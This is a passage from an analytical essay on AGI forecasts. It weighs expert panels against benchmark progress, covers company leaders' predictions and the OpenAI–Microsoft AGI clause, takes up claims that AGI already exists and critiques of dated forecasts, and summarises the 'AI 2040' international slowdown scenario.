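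An earlier forecast was also too late. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 the institute's experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

However, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the open problems all depend on mathematical reasoning. A forecaster who underestimated how fast it would improve got all three wrong for the same reason, so these errors are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

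### Whether the AGI dates should move

If a forecaster correctly judges how much progress AGI requires but underestimates how fast AI is improving, the forecast wait should shrink in proportion to the error. In spring 2026, the panel's median date was 24 years away. If AI improves twice as fast as the panel assumes, the wait falls to 12 years and the date moves to 2038.

The correction factor, and therefore the corrected date, depends almost entirely on which of the nearer forecasts best represents how far away AGI is. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach 97%, and they reached 94% in 13 months, between four and five times as fast. Dividing the panel's 24 years by 4.5 moves the date from 2050 to 2031. Forecasts of GDP and employment were about right, which suggests leaving the date at 2050.

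There is a good case for moving the date much earlier. The experts' time-horizon forecasts assume a slowdown that had not begun by November, and anyone who builds the same slowdown into an AGI forecast will get a date that is too late. In mathematics, AI did not stall for long when it went from doing well on tests to needing original ideas, which removes a common reason for expecting a long wait. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, and customers pay for AI because they find it useful, not because it does well on a benchmark.

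The first objection is that benchmarks differ from real work. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench, which the AI 2027 forecasts relied on, are much tidier than real AI research. Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who expected a much longer wait. They disagree mainly about how much progress towards HLMI a benchmark score indicates. A rapid rise in a score would therefore give Erdil no reason to change his date.

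Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores on average than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, by a margin small enough to be chance. So, at least in that year, benchmark accuracy gave no reason to put more trust in the early dates for HLMI.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction was clearly right, which makes the absence of rapid economic growth and mass job losses more puzzling. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly observes that models become more impressive at the pace that people with early AGI dates predict, but more useful at the pace that people with late dates predict.

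But the GDP forecasts are too weak as evidence about AGI to support Hanania's argument. Todd thought AGI might come by 2030, and he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. When people with early and late AGI dates make the same prediction, its success isn't evidence for either date.

AI revenue is also still too small to show up in national statistics. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is about a third of 1% of US output. If revenue kept growing at its 2025 pace, almost fivefold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half. GDP could therefore look normal until fairly close to AGI, even if AGI arrives early.

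The panel defines AGI by capability and cost, so a system could qualify before many firms had adopted it. Slow economic effects are therefore better evidence about when AI will transform the economy than about when AGI will arrive. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that experts thought US growth could rise to levels not seen since the Second World War under the fastest AI scenarios. That is far below the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Experts in the institute's work on the economy disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would exist.

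The record since 2025 therefore justifies earlier dates mostly for milestones that resemble the benchmarks, such as an automated coder. It justifies a smaller change for AGI as the panel defines it, which has to handle every non-physical occupation and so depends on the skills where AI improves most slowly. Fast progress in mathematics and coding gives little reason to expect those skills sooner, unless AI researchers use it to speed up progress on everything else.

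The experts' date of 2050 still looks too late, because their answers imply that time horizons will nearly stop growing, and there is no sign of that yet. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and LEAP is starting to supply them. The institute could test whether the panelists who were most accurate on FrontierMath and time horizons also give earlier dates for AGI. Epoch AI's comparison could not settle this, because 90% of its forecasters expected HLMI by 2040 and hardly any held the late dates common on the panel.

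## Company leaders' dates and claims that AGI already exists

Leaders of AI companies mostly expect AGI long before 2050, the median forecast of LEAP's experts. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted leaders of the most advanced laboratories among the forecasters who expected it within one to four years, or by 2030 at the latest. A few people in the industry think it is already here. These statements come mostly from interviews and blog posts, with little of the supporting detail that a survey or model provides, and some include no definition of AGI.

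### Elon Musk's end-2025 deadline

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made the clearest forecast whose deadline has passed. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The deadline for this second forecast was April 2026.

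*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk's reasons at length. He thought the hardware devoted to AI was increasing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, alongside many software breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's objection to forecasts based on the brain applies here too, because Musk did not estimate how much hardware an AI smarter than everyone would need.

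Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, says the prediction failed, and AI Forecast Ledger also grades it as missed. Musk's own later statements are better evidence, because he still placed the milestone in the future. At Davos in January 2026, weeks after the first deadline, he said AI could become smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or the end of 2027 at the latest.

Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* traces Musk's dates to 2017, when he responded to a study that forecast AI would outperform people at everything by 2060. The table also includes the August 2026 post reported in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026).

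| Musk's statement | Milestone | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperforms people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

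The predicted wait for AGI shrank between 2017 and 2024. Since then it has stayed at one to two years, while the predicted date has moved two or three years later. Free Press Journal's description of a timeline that keeps shrinking therefore fits only the earlier period. Someone who always expects AGI in about 18 months will be right eventually, so the current date is little help in estimating when AGI will arrive.

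The new date could still be right. Musk's August post excludes anything that involves "shaping atoms", which makes it close to a forecast of TED-AI (AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give that a 35–65% chance. They show their reasoning, whereas Musk was replying to a software executive's post about AI agents that hack computers. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 and the August 2026 predictions, which would have forced them to agree on what counts as a win, but he got no reply either time.

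### Amodei, Hassabis and Altman

In March 2025 the AFP reporter Tom Barfield quoted Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The statement will still be true if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, because it only requires that the chance of AGI arriving that year was above zero.

Another of Amodei's statements is easier to check. According to 80,000 Hours, around the start of 2025 he thought it quite likely that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" would exist within two to three years, meaning a very large number of AI systems that each work like an outstanding person. That puts the deadline at about the beginning of 2028. A country of geniuses is a more demanding milestone than AGI in OpenAI's sense, because it requires exceptional ability and enough computing power to run a very large number of systems.

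Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is usually more cautious. According to 80,000 Hours, he said at around the same time that AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. AI Forecast Ledger lists a different estimate of five to ten years. The two ranges overlap only at five years, so a journalist could fairly report that Hassabis expects AGI before 2030 or after it, depending on the interview.

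80,000 Hours attributes much of the optimism of early 2025 to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. These reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, seem to have impressed people inside the companies as much as the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded the most confident of the three but gave no year. In January 2025 he wrote that his company was sure it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim at superintelligence. The following month he wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Neither remark sets a date that could be missed, since a company could know how to build AGI and still need two years or ten to do it.

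Altman also became less attached to the term AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that around the time of the January post he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". By August 2025 he was calling it "not a super useful term", and OpenAI began to talk instead about building AI that can do research on its own. Gizmodo treats this as the industry backing away from its promise just after investors had committed trillions of dollars to data centres because of it. The shift can be read more charitably, since the AI Futures Project also moved its emphasis from AGI to the automation of AI research, which should come before AGI.

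### What leaders know and what they stand to gain

Executives have a real advantage because they see new models before anyone outside the company and know how much computing power they have ordered. Unreleased models accounted for part of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

But the advantage amounts to months rather than years. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed only about one month for it in their forecast of a superhuman coder. Seeing the next model early helps an executive predict what AI will do next year, but it helps much less in predicting whether AGI will take three years or fifteen, because that depends on problems no company has solved yet.

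Executives also gain from early dates. An investor who wants a return within ten years has little reason to fund a company that expects AGI in 2060, and a talented researcher is more likely to join one that seems close to building it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP in an article carried by Fortune (2025) that businesses have made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings about danger are partly a way to attract attention. Nathan Benaich, who predicts "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report*, also has a financial interest. He writes in the 2026 edition that he has invested in AI companies since 2013 (Benaich, 2026).

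Academic researchers were much less confident that the companies were on the right path. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the leaders' dates, because the question was about a method, and someone who thinks scaling alone won't be enough could still expect researchers to find the missing ideas within five years.

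Company leaders' short-term predictions have a mixed record. Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic, but Musk, Amodei and Altman made three of the four failed predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's small and unrepresentative collection.

Self-interest probably makes company leaders more willing to name early dates in public, but it is probably not the only reason they believe them. Many people with nothing to sell give later dates, including most of the LEAP panel, but some do not. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Lifland now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is at least as early as most of the executives' dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A company leader's date adds little to an independent forecast that already accounts for the company's published results.

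### AGI in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

For seven years, whether AGI had arrived could have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. The deal excluded AGI, and according to reports at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it.

OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that two companies signing a contract that depends on AGI need something more concrete. In 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, the companies defined AGI by a sum of money. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems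 were able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's technology could repay everything the early investors were entitled to. An AI that was extremely good at placing advertisements and did nothing else might pass, while one that could do every office job might fail if competitors sold similar systems and drove the price down to the cost of electricity. Because the test referred to the *ability* to generate profits, the companies could also have argued about a projection long before the money came in.

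OpenAI was far from making that much profit. Kahn reports that it told investors it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, burned $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030.

The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. From then on, if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) listed what would follow:

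- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, would end.
- OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of its revenue, though it would spread the payments it already owed over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

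Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Even so, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, so they wanted outsiders to decide. The announcement did not include the criteria the experts would apply.

This arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports that it is. They are very likely right about the payments and the licence. It is less clear whether a declaration of AGI would still affect Microsoft's rights to the research methods, because the announcement does not mention AGI, the expert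 panel or those methods.

The companies therefore relied first on a board's judgment, then on a profit figure, and then on a panel. They finally tied the main terms to fixed dates, even though they had good lawyers and a strong incentive to write a workable definition of AGI.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made headlines by saying "I think we've achieved AGI." He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed an unusual definition of AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, meaning it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman suggested this might be five to 20 years away.

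Huang made the test much easier by pointing out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people each pay 50 cents to use, and the business could then collapse. Two billion people paying 50 cents is a billion dollars, but Huang was describing a possibility and gave no example of an AI that had done it. If a million agents each launch an app and one becomes a craze, its success is mostly luck and is weak evidence that AI can run companies.

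A minute or so later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman had first asked about an AI that could do Huang's job, and to that question Huang's answer was no. Kahn adds that few AI researchers accept the billion-dollar definition, because building a business needs only some of the skills that people usually include in general intelligence.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the more serious claim that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, arguing that the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

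The vending machine example counts against the claim that a model matches people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, the phrase in Wikipedia's definition that Cotra also quotes. OpenAI's definition requires only "most" valuable work, so a system could fail with vending machines and still meet it. Cotra's more general point is a stronger objection to Ball's claim. She thinks AI agents are worse than people at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly, and that this explains why they beat experts at one-off tasks but do worse on long, open-ended projects. Most paid work consists of such projects. METR's measurements fit her view, since Opus 4.5 reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take people up to 27 minutes.

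Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" because she finds it so easy to water down. She prefers her own milestone, the self-sufficient AI population. With no humans left to help, robots would have to repair power stations, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Later the AIs would have to invent replacements for whatever materials ran out. This milestone reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides, because Cotra expects all this within ten years and suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that absurd.

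This milestone is also hard to measure, because nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and observers can't tell whether the few people still working in the supply chain are replaceable. That uncertainty might last a couple of years, which still leaves much less room for argument than there is about AGI, which some people think has already arrived and others think is decades away.

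Some researchers side with Ball. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and 22.3% of them, or 23 people, said AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, gives these answers:

| When AGI will exist | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
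| Already exists | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 66.0% |
| Later, or no estimate | 30.1% | – |
| Never | 3.9% | – |

The median respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031, over a decade before the 2042 date from the last AI Impacts survey. But Cybernews used a much looser definition than AI Impacts, which required AI to do "every task". Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. By late 2026, it was quite reasonable to think that AI met this definition.

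The sample of 103 is also small. Even if Cybernews had picked respondents at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. About six respondents said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some read the definitions loosely. Just over half thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The figure for superintelligence was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll.

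### Scoring AGI like an intelligence test

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, tried to settle such arguments with their test battery. A score of 100% means AGI, which they define as AI that matches a well-educated adult. They took the battery's ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Kahn describes as the best-supported model of human cognition.

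The scale makes it easy to calculate a date for AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a rise of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, which would put AGI in early 2029.

That date relies on two data points and assumes that the last percentage points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones. They may be harder, because long-term memory was among GPT-5's worst gaps, and once a model has full marks in mathematics, further improvement there brings it no closer to 100%.

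Weighting the domains equally causes a deeper problem. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total, so a system with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory would get 90%, which suggests it is nearly an AGI, even though it would forget every customer, colleague and instruction from the day before and could hold down very few jobs. A law firm would give reasoning far more weight than hearing, while a call centre might not. Equal weights remove the need to justify a ranking, but they don't correspond to any use that people have for AI.

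In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a framework that also has ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, but an AI has to match the median person in every one instead of on average. The system without a memory would fail. The comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, is less demanding than Hendrycks's. The researchers, who include DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, acknowledge that existing tests are weak for five of the ten abilities, and offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests.

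A test that requires every ability would exclude a blind physicist, who would fail on visual perception, though nobody would conclude that the physicist lacks general intelligence. People compensate for a missing ability by using others, and an AI might do the same by keeping written notes instead of remembering. These tests don't measure how well such a substitute works, so they can't show whether it is good enough.

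### What could grade "AGI 2027"

Benaich's team, which published its "AGI 2027" prediction in October 2026, is unusually good about checking its forecasts. Of 69 graded predictions since 2018, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The team requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that it can be proved wrong by a set date.

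"AGI 2027" meets only the last of the three requirements. Lee found that the only reason the team gives for expecting AGI in 2027 is that AI is progressing so fast. The report does document the speed. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late summer. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its model research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. As Lee argues, these figures show fast progress but don't connect it to AGI.

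A numeric threshold lets forecasters tell when a prediction has failed. In 2025 the team predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. People did start shopping with agents, but the team found no retailer above 5% and graded the prediction as a miss. Without the threshold, it could have counted the same events as a success.

In the prediction's defense, Lee says it may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. Lee also says that omitting a definition of AGI could be seen as honest, since nobody agrees on one and the choice largely decides the answer. But that disagreement would be a good reason to leave AGI off the list, and omitting the definition doesn't help whoever has to grade the prediction next year.

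The team could borrow a test from somebody else:

| Possible test | What would make it a hit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's test battery | A score of 100% | Long-term memory |
| Metaculus question | One system meets all four conditions | Assembling the model car |
| LEAP panel | More than half the panel agree that AGI exists | Every non-physical occupation has to qualify |
| Poll of researchers | A majority say AGI exists | The answer depends on the poll's definition |

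Two other forecasts on the team's own list might be more useful. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. It also predicts that a team of AIs will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. The first concerns learning on the job, the weakness that Cotra identified, and the second is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. If both failed, it would be hard to defend counting "AGI 2027" as correct. If both came true, the team would have a case for counting it as correct, though a sceptic could still object that neither forecast involves nursing, law or sales.

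The prediction's most likely grade may be "partial". In 2026 the team gave that grade to its forecast that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, because people did not broadly agree that the reported discoveries were significant. It gave the same grade to a forecast about the American midterm elections, partly because the report came out before the vote. The next report should appear in autumn 2027, months before the end of the year named in the prediction, and people will probably still disagree then about what AGI means.

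If the team waits to define AGI until it knows what next year's models can do, it can choose a definition that produces whichever grade it likes. It could avoid this by publishing a definition now. Under the definition Huang accepted in March 2026, for example, the prediction had come true six months before Benaich made it.

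## Reasons for naming a year, and objections to it

A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2027 may have to admit a mistake within about a year, while one who says only that it will probably arrive this century is unlikely to have to do so soon. Forecasters who name years accept this risk because they think a precise claim is more useful than a safe one. Critics reply that the evidence doesn't support such precision, or that a date for AGI directs attention to the wrong event.

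### Why forecasters name years

Kokotajlo and colleagues made *AI 2027* as concrete as they could because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They wanted critics to disagree publicly, so that people could judge years later who had been right, and they planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Publishing exact figures did attract useful criticism. For example, titotal showed how much the forecast depended on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, which would have been impossible if the group had said only that AGI was coming soon.

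Detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off and argues that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even when it is unlikely.

Dates also matter because preparation takes time. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass job losses will leave the first people affected unprotected. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) describes a similar problem for individuals. Someone who expects AI to replace all work within a few years might try to get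 rich before their skills lose their value, while someone who expects it to make people more productive should spend those years learning. A person who wrongly chooses to pursue money may miss the best time in history to build skills.

To calculate a year, a forecaster has to put a number on every step, and anyone can then change one number and see how far the date moves. In Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, for example, the present uplift affected the date much more than the uplift an automated coder would need. Knowing which numbers matter most helps researchers decide what to measure. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) names the gap between clean tasks and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions about AGI dates. Experimenters have tried to measure that gap by having AI manage a real café and a real shop, including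 the staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

A set of probabilities for different years would serve all these purposes at least as well as a single year. A single early year is useful mainly because it gets attention, which is also why company leaders with something to sell find early dates useful. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *View* that his group's latest scenario was meant to analyze carefully, not to persuade, while the columnist who interviewed him thinks the AI safety movement has so far used fear to motivate people. Both could be right, because a careful analysis can have a frightening title, as *AI 2027* did by naming a year earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

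### False precision and lost trust

Naming a single year makes a forecast look more exact than it is. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2026 to after 2050. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates among the least robust signals in the field, well below trends in computing power and investment, and advise decision-makers to "hold specific year predictions loosely".

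Forecasters can publish a range, but readers tend to remember the year and lose trust when it changes. When *AI 2027* moved its dates later, Antena 3 ran the Romanian headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The American blogger Twyman writes in *The Good News* that *AI 2027* had filled him with dread, but that he relaxed when he noticed its dates had moved past 2030, a change he thought had been made quietly. By the time he wrote this, the dates had moved earlier again.

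Twyman's reaction is only an anecdote, but it shows that a revision of two or three years can persuade someone that the whole warning was wrong. Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions healthy because they show forecasters responding to evidence.

Naming an early date can also draw money and staff away from problems AI is already causing. Sarma and colleagues add that rules written in a hurry may favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over start-ups. Nobody can measure how much research such rules discourage, so governments could easily underestimate the harm done by acting too early.

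### The "normal technology" objection

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think a date for AGI says little about when AI will transform work. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they agree that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. By "normal" they mean that its effects will arrive the way those of earlier powerful technologies did, in stages. Slides that Narayanan presented in 2025 give each stage its own measure:

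| Stage | Example from software | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much they speed people up |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics |

Most AGI dates refer to the first stage. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started even in software. His main evidence is the electrification of factories, which he discussed in a talk transcribed in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took them 40 years to learn to send power wherever they wanted it and to reorganise buildings, training and hiring around the assembly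 line. He expects companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to be disappointed in the same way. According to the 2025 slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan stated the conclusion more bluntly in July 2026, saying that no milestone companies could reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument allows for extremely capable AI. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as expecting AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody can specify, such as figuring out what to do next, because they would be reluctant to trust AI with unknown risks.

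This prediction is about what people will choose to delegate, so a capability test can't refute it. Competition might still prove it wrong if companies that let AI make these decisions outperform those that don't.

Narayanan thinks the comparison with past technologies holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it. This exception includes the development that the AI Futures Project is trying to date, which is AI that improves itself. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the history of electricity may no longer be a good guide.

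Automated research might speed up AI progress without changing its character. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, imagines two outcomes. In one, AI improves along familiar lines, only faster, and pundits complain about empty promises. In the other, AI makes new kinds of advances that its developers can explain but did not make themselves. The evidence so far fits the first outcome better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but people still direct the research.

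### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend using dates to structure scenarios. A government could prepare for AGI arriving in 2029, 2040 or 2060 without deciding which date is right, just as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The government would start with measures that help in every scenario, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems.

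The government would also decide in advance what evidence should make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest doubting the later dates if AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened, but both could in 2027. METR's 27-hour time horizon would pass two working weeks (80 hours) around May if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. By Anthropic's count, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's model research in August, and that share was rising fast.

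Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to take effect as soon as a dangerous capability exists, even if no product uses it yet, and to be planned for the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can wait until job losses have been measured, provided the government has already built the system for delivering it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

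Sarma and colleagues warn against using such indicators to trigger automatic responses, because policy has changed little even though AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years. But if reaching a threshold requires no response, officials can ignore it. A government could reduce this risk by naming who must review its plans, and by when, once AI reaches the threshold.

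### A safety programme that takes four years

For many decisions, the chance of AGI by a particular year matters more than the median date. For example, a government that starts a four-year safety programme in December 2026 needs to know the chance that AGI will arrive before the programme is ready at the end of 2030.

Forecasts with similar medians can imply very different risks that the programme will be late. In 2022 Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2040, and in January 2023 Samotsvety's median for AGI was 2041. But Cotra gave a 15% chance by 2030 and Samotsvety gave 31%, so Samotsvety's forecast implies about twice the risk despite its slightly later median.

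That difference can change the decision. Suppose, with made-up figures, that being late would cost $10 billion and that spending an extra $1 billion would halve the chance of it. The extra spending would prevent an expected loss of $750 million under Cotra's probability and $1.55 billion under Samotsvety's, so it is worth the money only under Samotsvety's.

Some current forecasts suggest that four years is too long. The technology vendor Apolo quotes a co-founder of a leading AI company who puts the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Anyone who accepts that figure should look for a faster programme, even if they are very uncertain about the median date for AGI.

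The year AGI arrives would make a large difference to this programme. If the government had started it in early 2026, it would be ready for AGI at the end of 2030 but about three years late for AGI in early 2027. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, say it makes little practical difference which of those two years AGI arrives in.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The semiconductor industry based its plans on it, and companies feared falling behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for AGI could similarly attract investors and researchers and so bring AGI closer, while a late date could discourage them.

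Forecasting an early date can also prompt regulation that delays AGI past that date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development, and the forecast alarms governments enough to create a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent AGI by then. The overall chance falls to 35% (70% of 50%), although the original forecast was correct for the case where nobody slows development.

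It is hard to predict how a dated scenario will influence policy. According to the Croatian tportal article *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. Antena 3 reports that he seemed to refer to it while discussing an AI arms race with China. The scenario presents that race as the danger, but a politician could conclude from it that America needs to win. Vance's remarks show that the scenario got attention in government, but not that it changed policy.

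People who believe early dates don't necessarily slow down AI development. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) expects an unprecedented class of technology, possibly within two years. Clark thinks it would probably be good to slow down and give people more time to prepare, but expects development to continue at great speed unless countries coordinate a global slowdown.

### AI 2040: a date as a policy target

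*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, describes how such a slowdown might work. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and states that this "Plan A" is not its authors' best guess about what will happen. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, according to the project's announcement.

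In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029. They track down almost all AI chips and keep them in data centres that both can inspect. Companies then improve AI under a shared limit until it matches top human experts in 2035. At that point they pause and use it to work on making superintelligence safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, so governments would have to start on it before they needed it.

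The target is 2040 because the safety work takes time but a delay becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, gives four reasons in Astral Codex Ten for not waiting much longer:

- Agreements between rivals break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties lasted a few decades.
- A country that hid 1.5% of its own AI computing power from inspectors might build superintelligence with it after somewhat more than a decade.
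- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a dangerous AI might need only the kind of hardware a university owns, which inspectors could not track.
- Other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue in the meantime.

These reasons support a delay of a decade or two better than they support 2040 in particular. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon after the safety work in the story "just for narrative flow".

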